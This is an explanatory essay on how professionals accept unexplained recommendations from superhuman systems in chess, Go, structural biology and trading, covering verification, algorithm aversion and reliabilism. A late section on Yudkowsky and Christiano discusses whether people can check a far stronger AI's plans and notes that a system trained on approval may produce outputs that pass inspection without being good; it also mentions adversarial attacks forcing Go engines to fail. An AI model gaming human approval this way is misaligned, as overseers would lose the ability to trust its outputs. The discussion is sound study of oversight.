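# Human acceptance of unexplained superhuman AI recommendations in chess, Go, protein science and trading

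## What it means to check a machine's recommendation

Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for roughly two decades, and Go programs since about 2016. Structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, use shapes predicted by a program called AlphaFold. Trading firms let statistical models choose what to buy and sell. Professionals in all four fields act on unexplained recommendations, which come without reasons they can follow. They have done so long enough to leave a record of what they first required of the machines and what they later stopped requiring. Few other experts have worked for years with a machine that does part of their job better than they do.

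Chess players begin relying on machines before the game. They study openings with an engine, a program that recommends moves, and memorize the results. According to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory. In August 2024 Ian Nepomniachtchi, a Russian grandmaster who had twice played for the world title, met the American Fabiano Caruana at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Caruana's opening almost certainly surprised Nepomniachtchi, yet he quickly played a very rare tenth move, and Caruana guessed that Nepomniachtchi had prepared it for a tournament in April. On move 18 Nepomniachtchi pushed a pawn almost instantly, which lost the game to a standard tactic in that opening. McShane (2024), a grandmaster who writes a chess column for The Spectator, supposes that Nepomniachtchi remembered the pawn push from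 a slightly different position.

That is a guess, and the moves alone cannot show what Nepomniachtchi knew. If it is right, he remembered a good move but not why it was good, since a player who had the reason in mind would have noticed that it no longer applied. Other players describe the same weakness. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, writes in an extract in ThePrint that playing a move is also about "remembering why the move is being made", and that he hesitates when he has only a broad idea of where it might work. *Memory*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, warns that a player who learns a line as a random sequence has no logic to fall back on when the opponent deviates. Still, memory alone is often enough. The India Forum describes a game in which Arjun Erigaisi repeated the first 20 moves of a game played three years earlier and remembered the best way to continue.

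### Three kinds of check

A check by reasons means that a person understands why the output is right. A chess player does this by trying the opponent's replies one after another until each has an answer. The work is slow, and the machine makes it easy to skip. McShane (2022), in *Wetware*, admits that his brain "goes to sleep" while Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, is running. He adds that players don't retain its answers unless they have asked a question. Human judgement doesn't fully pass this check either. *Memory* cites the psychologist Herbert Simon's estimate that a grandmaster knows 1.8 million patterns, which no grandmaster could list. But a grandmaster can usually defend a particular move with variations and a plan.

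People sometimes supply the missing reasons themselves, which does not check the recommendation. In the best-known case, retold in a University of Houston essay, IBM's Deep Blue made a move that looked like an inexcusable blunder in the first game of its 1997 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Nate Silver has argued that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. After Deep Blue won the match, its designers attributed the move to a bug. Programmers face the same puzzle with their own code. Andrew Lea, who has written a chess engine and describes the work for BCS, the British professional body for computing, lists "was that genius or bug?" among the questions that a curious move raises.

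Checking by results means judging a recommendation by how often its source has been right before, without examining the recommendation itself. Chess players summarise such a record in an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a lead of *d* points predicts an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 91 points from 100 games for a lead of 400. This check takes the user almost no effort at the moment of use, but it gives one figure for all the source's outputs. If a source errs once in a hundred cases, its record does not show which case will be wrong, and the figure applies to a new case only as far as that case resembles the old ones.

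A check by measurement compares a particular output with something that people obtained independently of the machine. A biologist with a predicted protein shape can determine the real shape by experiment, for instance with X-ray crystallography, and compare the two. This shows whether the prediction is right, to within the error of the experiment, but not why the program produced it. It also takes the labour that the prediction was meant to save, so in practice people measure a sample of predictions and trust the rest on the basis of a check by results.

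Many professions have a checkability requirement, a rule or norm that people may use an output only if a person can confirm that it is good before acting on it. A person can meet this requirement by following the reasons for the output or by taking a measurement before acting. Whether a system's good track record also meets it is debatable, because the record is evidence that an output is likely to be right but doesn't confirm that particular output.

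### Unexplained is not the same as uncheckable

An output can be checked as strictly as possible even when it lacks any reason an expert would recognise. The clearest example is the endgame tablebase, a database that holds the result of every possible position with a given small set of chess pieces. *Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) explains that tablebases are possible because a few pieces can form relatively few distinct positions, even though the possible sequences of moves are still very many. King and queen against king, for example, has fewer than 40,000 positions. From the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs wrote programs that went through every position in such endgames.

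The program works backwards from checkmate. It lists every position in which Black is checkmated, then every position in which White can mate at once, then every position in which White can mate next move whatever Black plays, and so on until the list stops growing. In an ending that only White can win, the remaining positions are draws. A separate program then checks the table for consistency. For example, a position labelled "mate in three half-moves" must lead to one labelled "mate in two". Any mismatch reveals an error, so a finished table that passes the check contains a proof for every move.

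The user of a tablebase sees which moves win, which draw and how quickly, as Chess Mail's *Secrets of 7-man endgames* describes, but the winning moves may look unlike anything a human would play. Thompson found a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights. Cox quotes the chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through it and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before, although "every move is the truth". Later tables, which cover all endings with up to seven pieces, contain a forced mate in 549 moves. Experts can use shorter wins if they study them. *A Database as a Second* recounts how Jan Timman prepared for an adjourned game at Linares in 1992 with published computer analysis of two bishops against a knight, and beat Jonathan Speelman. The same article adds that the databases had left grandmaster play largely unaffected.

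Endgame tables now cover some positions with eight pieces. Lichess' *Op1* describes a set for positions in which at least one white and one black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These positions make up only 1.3 per cent of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice. One is an ending that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew in 1976; the table shows a win for White that is tricky to find even with an engine. In another, from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, analysts needed about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move held the draw, which a table lookup now confirms.

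Chess players can use such tables to check their engines. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black had a forced mate in 370 moves and only one move that kept it. A strong engine, using six-piece tables and running for a minute on a modern laptop, picked that move, but it rated Black as only slightly better, so its numerical evaluation was badly off. A user without the larger table had no way of knowing this.

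Trading is the opposite case, where an output comes with reasons but nobody can confirm it beforehand. Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise tomorrow because funds that had to sell it this week have finished selling. Anyone can follow the argument, but nobody can check the forecast until tomorrow. Even then, the price will be only weak evidence of whether the forecast was sound, because sound forecasts of this kind fail almost as often as they succeed.

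### How the machines reach their outputs

A chess engine combines search with evaluation. In the classic design that Lea sets out, the program examines all its own moves, all the replies to them and so on, then scores the position at the end of each line. It passes these scores back through the earlier positions, each of which takes the highest score among its successors if White is to move and the lowest if Black is. A typical position allows about 36 moves, so a search of ten half-moves would cover 36^10, or 3.7 million billion, positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta avoids most of them, because once the program has found one reply that refutes a candidate move, it can skip the remaining replies. If it examines the best moves first, the effective number of branches falls from 36 to its square root, 6, and the same depth takes about 60 million positions.

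Few of the lines a chess program searches end in mate or a certain draw, so the program needs a formula to score unfinished positions. Programmers used to write this formula by hand, with terms for features such as material and king safety, and a patient reader could trace a score back to those terms. Stockfish has used a neural network for this since 2020, and nobody can read the network's millions of weights as a list of chess ideas.

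An engine shows the user its best move, a score such as the +1.27 pawns in McShane's example, and usually the line of play it has calculated. The line partly explains the move, because a player can replay it, try alternatives against it and often find the point. The user doesn't see the lines the engine discarded or the reasons for its score for the final position. A spectator can judge a player's move by the score alone. ChessBase discusses a game in which Ding Liren, later world champion, thought for nearly seven minutes and passed over a bishop move that an engine scored at −2.91, roughly an extra piece for Black. Viewers who followed such games with an engine remarked that top players "always keep making blunders", though presumably few of them would have found the bishop move themselves.

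Go resisted this design. The board allows about 10^170 positions, and programmers never found a handwritten formula that scored them well. AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used two neural networks instead. Its policy network assigns each legal move a probability, which tells the search where to look first. Its value network estimates from a position alone who will win. As Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recounts, the program first learned plausible moves from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a game the search repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

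*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result so far in the positions that follow move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability the policy network gives the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* is a constant. The search tries high-probability moves early but keeps returning to them only if the positions that follow turn out well. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

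DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, starting from random play. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi and beat Stockfish. Players who study with Go programs of this type see a few candidate moves, each with a probability of winning and often an estimated lead in points. Even a move as strange as AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee, which commentators at first took for a mistake, would appear as a point on the board with a percentage beside it.

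AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into from the order of the amino acids in its chain. It collects the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines them up. Where two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network, which DeepMind trained on shapes that biologists had already determined by experiment, turns this evidence into coordinates for the atoms. The user sees a three-dimensional model and a confidence score for each part of it, the pLDDT, but not how the network weighed the evidence or how the chain physically folds. Hassabis puts the number of predicted structures at 200 million, far more than laboratories could ever measure one by one, so most users rely on AlphaFold's record, including its results in blind tests on proteins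 whose shapes its makers had not seen.

A trading model makes forecasts from signals, which are quantities that have correlated with later price movements in the past, such as last week's return or the balance between buy and sell orders. The simplest model's forecast is a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, where the *x*'s are the signals and the *w*'s are weights that the firm fits to past data. A trader can read those weights and ask whether each makes economic sense. Larger models feed hundreds of signals into a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, which a trader cannot interpret this way. The trader sees a forecast or an order and the running profit or loss, while an outside investor may see only the profit or loss. Neither can see whether a signal reflects something lasting about the market or an accident of the data, and a backtest, which tries the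 strategy on past prices, can mislead them about this.

Live trading results also accumulate slowly. If a model predicts the direction of a price correctly 51% of the time, the standard error of its success rate over *n* independent trades is 0.5/√*n*, so its edge over a coin toss reaches two standard errors only after 10,000 trades. By contrast, an evening of games is enough to show that one chess engine is much stronger than another.

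### The four fields compared

| Field | Checks available | When the result arrives | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Reasons, in part, by replaying lines; results; measurement only where tablebases reach | At the end of the game, within hours | A game, rating points, prize money |
| Go | Reasons, in part; results; no measurement of whole-board positions | At the end of the game, within hours or a day or two | A game, ranking, prize money |
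| Structural biology | Results, from blind tests; measurement, by experiment; reasons only in part | After weeks to years, or never if nobody runs the experiment | Wasted laboratory work, a false finding, a drug project on the wrong track |
| Trading | Results, with much noise; reasons for simple models; no measurement before the trade | Seconds to months for one trade, thousands of trades for the model | Money, at worst the firm, sometimes losses for others in the market |

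There are three competing views of this history. The first is that experts stop asking for a machine's reasons once it beats them, and the requirement to check lapses without anyone deciding to drop it. Defenders of the professionals reply that testing the results is a sufficient check, and that the experts replaced a check they could no longer carry out with one they could. Sceptics of both views say that we can learn little from these fields about AI agents, which act for a person instead of only recommending actions, because a game or a protein offers a clear standard of success that much of an agent's work will lack.

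## The view that people stop asking for reasons once a machine wins

Those who think professionals stop asking for reasons once a machine wins attribute this to competition rather than laziness. They argue that when a strategy nobody can explain starts to win, players who adopt it beat those who wait until they understand it. Those who waited must then copy it or accept worse results, and eventually everyone who is still winning has copied it. Teachers still value reasons and explain them to pupils, but players can compete without knowing them.

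Professional chess players describe a similar pressure to use engines. Judit Polgár, a Hungarian grandmaster who once ranked eighth in the world, prepared on paper as a child. She told Wilkenfeld, in an interview in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, that by the early 2000s a player without an engine was "going to be falling behind". She struggled with the change because the computer kept showing her that her creative ideas were "not necessarily good ones". Wilkenfeld concludes that professionals had no choice but to accept what the engines showed, and adds that they also sought it out.

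Garry Kasparov changed how he trained as chess software became more useful. In 1987 he prepared for a match against eight German players with an early version of ChessBase, a database of past games, and won 7–1. But he found the engines of the early 1990s useless for serious training because they played "ugly and inhuman" chess, even when they were dangerous opponents. Once they improved, he used them to recheck his openings and test accepted ideas. In 2010 he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that "humans today are starting to play more like computers".

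*Notes on Chess and AI*, an essay by a strong competitive player, gives the bluntest defence of this behaviour. It argues that chess players are not there to create art or show understanding: "The goal of playing chess is to win chess games." On this account, competitive chess never required that people be able to check the reasons for a move. Players worked out reasons because reasons helped them find good moves. When a machine found better moves without them, players lost a method of finding moves but broke no rule by accepting the machine's. A teacher, whose job is to improve a pupil's understanding, will see the same change as a loss.

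### Which parts of the argument are factual

Almost every step is a factual claim, and some have much better evidence than others. Nobody disputes that unexplained strategies win at chess. In the TechSpot article on memorized openings, Jacobs puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. An 800-point lead predicts about 99 points from 100 games if engine and human ratings are comparable, which is uncertain because engines and humans rarely play each other.

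It is hard to show that adopting a machine's moves early helps players win. Strong players with time and money for preparation may adopt the moves first, and they would win more games anyway. A fair comparison would follow the same players before and after they adopted a particular move, or compare players of equal strength.

Even if adopters do have an edge, that edge alone would increase their share of the field slowly. Suppose adopters score 55 per cent against players who wait, a lead of about 35 Elo points, and both groups score 50 per cent among themselves. If the two groups grow or shrink each season in proportion to their average scores, the ratio of adopters to others rises by about a tenth per season, and adopters need more than forty seasons to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the field. Go professionals took up the machines' opening moves within a few years. Selection among players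 can't account for that speed, so most of them must have copied the moves, as Polgár did, before bad results forced them to.

Players who wait have options besides copying the engine or losing. Jacobs describes younger grandmasters who deliberately play the engine's second-best move because opponents won't have studied it. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who will challenge for the world title, the 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose a move in the Ruy Lopez, an old and heavily analysed opening, that engines had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former challenger commentating on the game, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. The opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. Players who depart from the engine's first choice can still use the engine to estimate how much a move concedes and judge whether the surprise is worth it.

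The evidence is most mixed on whether understanding now survives only in teaching. Ján Markoš, who represented Slovakia for many years, claims in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* (2026) that chess players hardly look for answers themselves any more. In *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book*, Fraser quotes an article that similarly concludes that deep strategy has become secondary for players who learned from computers. But Fraser also describes how Roman Vidonyak trains Javokhir Sindarov, one of the strongest young grandmasters. They work on 17 key skills at the board without a computer, eight hours a day for 10 to 14 days at a time.

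Sindarov presumably puts up with this because it wins games. Organisers ban engines during play, so a player has to manage alone once the memorized moves run out. No More Marking's *Three things chess can teach us about education* argues that chess players use computers sensibly largely because of this ban, since during a game they can use only what they have learned from the machine. That suggests a narrower version of the argument, in which competition removes the need for reasons only where a player can memorize the answer. In fields where people can still consult the machine at the decisive moment, being unable to memorize the answer doesn't preserve the need for reasons.

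Spectators always have access to the machine's evaluation. A column in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Stroj, za katerega se predpostavlja, da ve* ("The machine that is supposed to know"), describes the evaluation bar under a broadcast game, which jumps when a player makes an innocent-looking mistake. Commentators then know that something important has happened but may not yet know why. The columnist worries less that understanding will become unattainable than that people will stop missing it.

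### A Go school without prizes

Competition can't be the whole explanation, because some people copy machines when they have nothing to win. A Go teacher who began working at a new online school in 2020 described this in a 2026 essay. The school ran a practice league with no ratings or prizes, so the teachers did not expect cheating. Soon some students were playing better games than the teachers could. In a few games, both players chose the engine's top moves throughout. The teacher estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually.

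The teacher later interviewed many of them. Most had set out to play a normal game, got stuck on an awkward move, and looked at a second screen where an engine was already running. Others wanted to protect their standing in the school. Some of these played only moves that lost no more than a certain number of points by the engine's evaluation. The teacher was shocked that the students still felt in control. They described the engine as a tool that brought out abilities they already had, and believed they were still thinking for themselves and improving.

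The teacher considered this an illusion. Students who nod along to an engine's moves learn very little, and discover this only when the engine is gone. The essay compares them to students in a mathematics exam who had memorized rules and worked examples but could not answer simple questions of an unfamiliar kind. From such cases, the teacher concludes much more broadly that people underestimate how willingly they will hand over their culture, economy and autonomy to AI, even when no money is at stake. The AI only has to be passably good at the task, not superhuman. In a separate analysis of professional games, the teacher argues that play has improved only in the opening, where players can memorize the machine's moves.

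The essay describes one teacher's experience. Its figures are estimates that rest partly on the teacher's judgement of which games looked too good, and the students who agreed to talk may differ from those who did not. The teacher presents the essay as intuitions from anecdote and does not claim rigour. It does support the point that money is unnecessary, though the students guarding their image had a different incentive. They were also breaking a rule in private, so they are a poor guide to professionals who prepare openly with engines.

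The essay also contains evidence against its own pessimism. Prestigious online tournaments required players to sit in front of a camera, and this seemed to stop nearly all the cheating, although a determined cheat could easily have got round it. If so, many players copied only because it was effortless, and a small obstacle was enough to restore the norm against it. Even before there were machines worth copying, Go players learned *joseki*, established corner sequences that leave both players about equal, by copying stronger players, often long before they understood the moves. Unlike players who copy a machine, though, they could ask the stronger player to explain.

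### Can a person check a much stronger player's move?

Everything so far assumes that people could follow the machine's reasons if they made the effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denies this for systems far more capable than people. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he argues that such a system searches among options people never consider, and that its plans take effect in a world people understand poorly. He concludes that any plan powerful enough to matter would depend on facts its human checkers lack. He also reasons that if people can foresee everything a plan will do, the system that made it is weaker than they are in that domain.

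Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field. Factoring is a standard example, since finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take years of computing, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply them to confirm the answer.

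A move in Go comes with no such proof. DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol about one time in ten thousand, so the move was hard to find. To confirm that it was good, a player would need a satisfactory answer to every reply Lee could make, then to every reply after that. If Lee had about 250 legal replies at each turn, and someone supplied the right answer to each one, looking ten half-moves beyond move 37 would mean following 250⁵ lines, or about a trillion. Players reduce this number by ignoring replies that look pointless, but they judge which ones to ignore with the same intuition that led commentators to think move 37 was a mistake.

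Christiano's claim holds up better for bad moves. A strong reply may force the capture of a large group of stones, and a moderate player can follow a forced sequence that only a strong player would have found. The claim also holds up better at the end of the game, when anyone who knows the rules can count the score. So in Go people can often verify that a move fails, and can always verify who won, but they usually can't verify beforehand that a quiet move is good, which is what they would have to do under a checkability requirement.

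People with an engine at hand can easily think they have evaluated a move when they have only recognised it after seeing the answer. The Go teacher noticed that people who suspect a player of cheating tend to run the game through their own engine, see the move it recommends, and decide that the move was natural after all.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on what happens when a check fails. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he says that every difficulty he lists could be overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Go players have unlimited retries. If an unexplained move turns out to be bad, they lose a game and stop playing it. Go therefore supports his claim that people can't check the plans of a much stronger player, but his conclusion that this is lethal also assumes that the first serious mistake can't be undone. A Go engine also doesn't choose its moves to win the approval of the person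 studying them. A system that learns from people's approval may produce outputs that pass inspection without being good, which would make even Christiano's easier task of evaluation less reliable.

### Do people trust algorithms too little?

The main empirical objection to this view is that psychologists have often found people reluctant to defer to a winning machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how well applicants to a business school had done as students. Some first saw a statistical model make forecasts, some made forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's. The human forecasts contained 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's. In the first experiment, roughly two thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts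 chose it, against about a quarter of those who had. Seeing the model beat the human did not make participants more likely to choose it. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached a different result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated a quantity, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise the estimate. Everyone saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured the weight of advice,

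(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. In the weight experiment the average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. But professionals who worked on US national security and made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered.

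Dietvorst and colleagues' participants watched the model make errors, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly judged an algorithm they had never seen at work. Later studies suggest that perceived competence explains much of the remaining difference in results. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, produced both aversion and appreciation by changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a response tailored to the individual. Both conditions hold for chess and Go openings.

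Longer experience can also reduce aversion to algorithms. Filiz and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion through Experience*, had participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with the help of a program that was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants relied on the program more as feedback showed them how poor their own forecasts were. Professional players have seen a much longer record of machine performance, and rejecting a good algorithm repeatedly loses them games to rivals rather than a small bonus. Aversion of the kind that Dietvorst and colleagues found may therefore delay adoption in chess and Go without preventing it.

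Most of these experiments measure how far people rely on a machine, not whether they want its reasons. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring the latter. It found that people resisted a program that recommended jokes, even though it predicted their tastes better than other people did, partly because they felt they understood human recommenders better. Explaining how the program worked reduced the resistance. Reasons, or at least the sense of having them, affect people who have no long record of the machine's performance to go on.

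A little control can have a similar effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered participants a model that predicted students' test scores. Just under half chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about 70 per cent did when they could adjust each forecast, even by as little as two percentile points. The Go students who picked their own moves from among those the engine rated acceptable had similar control, and likewise felt that the decisions were theirs. If an employer or software company wants people to accept a machine's outputs, letting them make small adjustments may work better than giving an explanation, but it does not check whether the outputs are right.

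The experiments also imply that acceptance should differ between fields. Engines make few errors that a human player can notice, so a chess professional rarely sees the kind of mistake that put off Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. A trader whose profitable model is right 51 per cent of the time sees it fail on 49 of every 100 trades.

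## The view that tested results are a sufficient check

Defenders of professional chess and Go players accept that the players copy moves they can't explain, but argue that they gave up no check by doing so, because results had always decided which moves were good. Players dropped openings that kept losing, however well they could explain them, and a Go player who copied a corner sequence from a stronger player was relying on that player's record. Reasons mattered mainly for choosing between untried moves. When strong programs arrived, players judged them by their results, as they had always judged one another, and the programs did better than any person had.

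Doctors, too, have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Some treatments with persuasive explanations did harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, reasoning that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Some writers on medical ethics conclude that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where people understand causes poorly, and call a general preference for simpler but less accurate programs a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* disagrees, arguing that clinicians may reasonably prefer a program they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't.

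Under the medical argument, doctors may use an opaque program only for the exact task on which tests have established its accuracy. The tests should cover several sets of patients and compare the program with existing care, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the exact task matters. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was true in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the prediction. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

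### Reliability without following the steps

The usual terms for this problem come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all. Chess engines easily meet the stronger definition. A person who checked one position every second without sleeping would need nearly two years to check the 60 million positions in a search of ten half-moves. Humphreys asks how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, but leaves the question open.

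In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result from a reliable computer simulation, meaning one that tends to produce true results, even without following its steps. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but when a good machine makes one, the next is likely to be good too.

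Researchers must still have grounds for calling a simulation reliable, and those grounds must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek list four:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- robustness, which is agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the techniques involved
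- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one following individuals and the other regional populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill. Durán and Formanek do not measure how much each ground contributes, and they admit that they can't say where the chain of grounds ends.

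A match record gives chess and Go players the third ground and part of the first, because winning is the result they want. Agreement between engines adds robustness only if the engines differ enough, since programs that all learned by playing against themselves may share the same mistakes.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and insists that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", so winning matches would not by itself satisfy this later version of the theory. His example is a program that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning it would give a random member of the criminal group a higher score than a random member of the other group about 95 times in 100. When Wu and Zhang assigned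 the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs.

Durán still calls the program unreliable, because nobody has grounds to believe that a face reveals whether someone is a criminal. The test showed that the program could sort photographs into two groups its makers had supplied, but the makers drew a conclusion about criminality. The gap between test and claim is small in chess, where a match measures what a player cares about. It is wider in structural biology, where a test may show that a protein's predicted shape matches an experiment, while a drug designer wants to know whether a particular molecule will bind to the protein.

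### Duede's objection to relying on the record alone

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but that past success alone is not enough to justify it, for two reasons. First, training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave differently in use, and scientists can't tell from the test which one they have. Second, in many fields extreme cases are common enough that even a large test will miss important ones.

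He then asks whether people could trust a network as they trust instruments or experts. A thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, and people could rely on it before they understood this, once they had learned when it worked. No such physical process connects a network's output to its subject. A conventional computer simulation has too many steps to check, but scientists know its equations and how it solves them, whereas nobody can state the rules a trained network follows. A physicist may accept a theorem because of the reputation of the mathematician who proved it, but somebody must have been able to check the proof. This weakens the comparison with Go players who copied stronger players, since those players could ask for reasons.

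Duede hopes that experiments on the networks themselves will eventually provide better grounds. In separate work he argues that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests where to look. In one case, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from geometric ones, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time. They identified the three geometric quantities that mattered most and made a conjecture. After finding exceptions, they revised the conjecture and proved the revised version, so readers of the proof don't need to trust the network.

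A chess player who memorizes an engine's surprising move and plays it without knowing why it is good is relying on the output itself, and so needs a theory such as computational reliabilism to justify the choice. A player who works out why the move is good before playing it does not need one.

### How much a match record proves

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, AlphaGo would still have had a 6 in 32 chance (18.75 per cent) of winning at least four of the five. The 95 per cent lower bound on its true win rate against Lee is about 34 per cent, so the score alone could not rule out that Lee was the stronger player.

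Around New Year 2017 a later version of AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master, won 60 fast games against professionals and lost none. A program that wins each game with probability *p* wins 60 in a row with probability *p*⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.951

so the 95 per cent lower bound on the win rate is about 95 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. An equal player would have had less than one chance in a billion billion of producing this record. But the games were fast, which probably favoured the machine, and the record is still compatible with one loss in every 20 games.

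Both calculations concern whole games, and a program can win nearly all its games while still playing some poor moves. A tester needs about 10,000 games to detect that a single opening move changes the win rate by one percentage point, the same as the number of trades needed to confirm the trading model's 51 per cent. An engine can play that many games against itself, but the results measure how good the move is when an engine plays the rest of the game, and a person who copies the move has to play on without the engine.

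### The assumption that future cases resemble past ones

Using a record of tested results to judge a new case assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. Durán and Formanek explicitly assume that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. The record contains only past cases, so it can't establish that a new case is similar to them.

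Suppose a system errs at a rate *e* on the kinds of case that people have tested and at a rate *e*′ on other kinds, which make up a fraction *q* of future cases. Its overall error rate will be

(1 − *q*)*e* + *qe*′

If *e* is 5 per cent, *e*′ is 50 per cent and a tenth of future cases are of an untested kind, the overall rate is 9.5 per cent, nearly double the tested rate. If an opponent can force the untested kind of case every time, *q* becomes 1 and the system fails half the time. Researchers later found a way to do this to strong Go engines.

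Relying on tested results is safest in chess and Go, where the rules and starting position stay the same, though only if the opponent isn't searching for the AI's weaknesses. It is least safe in trading, because other firms may find the same signal and trade on it until the profit disappears. In structural biology, predictions deserve less confidence for proteins that are less like those in the tests.

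When results come too late to guide a decision, reliabilists propose testing the system earlier on cases whose answers the testers already know. Trading firms do something similar with backtests, but these use old prices and so rely even more heavily on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Developers can also tune a system until it does well on a particular test. Durán warns that they can manufacture high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings, and he wants scientific standards and professional integrity to guard against this. Blind tests, such as AlphaFold's, make such manipulation harder. If a user finds a kind of case that the tests missed, testers can add it and measure again, but this helps only users who can recover from the first failure.

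Rare but serious errors are harder for a reliabilist to answer. Suppose a face-recognition program is right about suspects nearly every time but once leads the police to an innocent person. The error hardly changes the success rate, yet many people would stop calling the program reliable. A reliabilist can reply that the program is still reliable and that the police were wrong to arrest someone on its word alone. But then a record good enough to justify a belief may not be good enough to justify an action. A defence of computational reliabilism in medicine, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, accepts that trust for practical purposes may need stricter standards and calls for people to stay involved in decisions. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* likewise argues that responsible users can't just assume a system is correct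 when an error could have moral or legal consequences. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### What would count against each side

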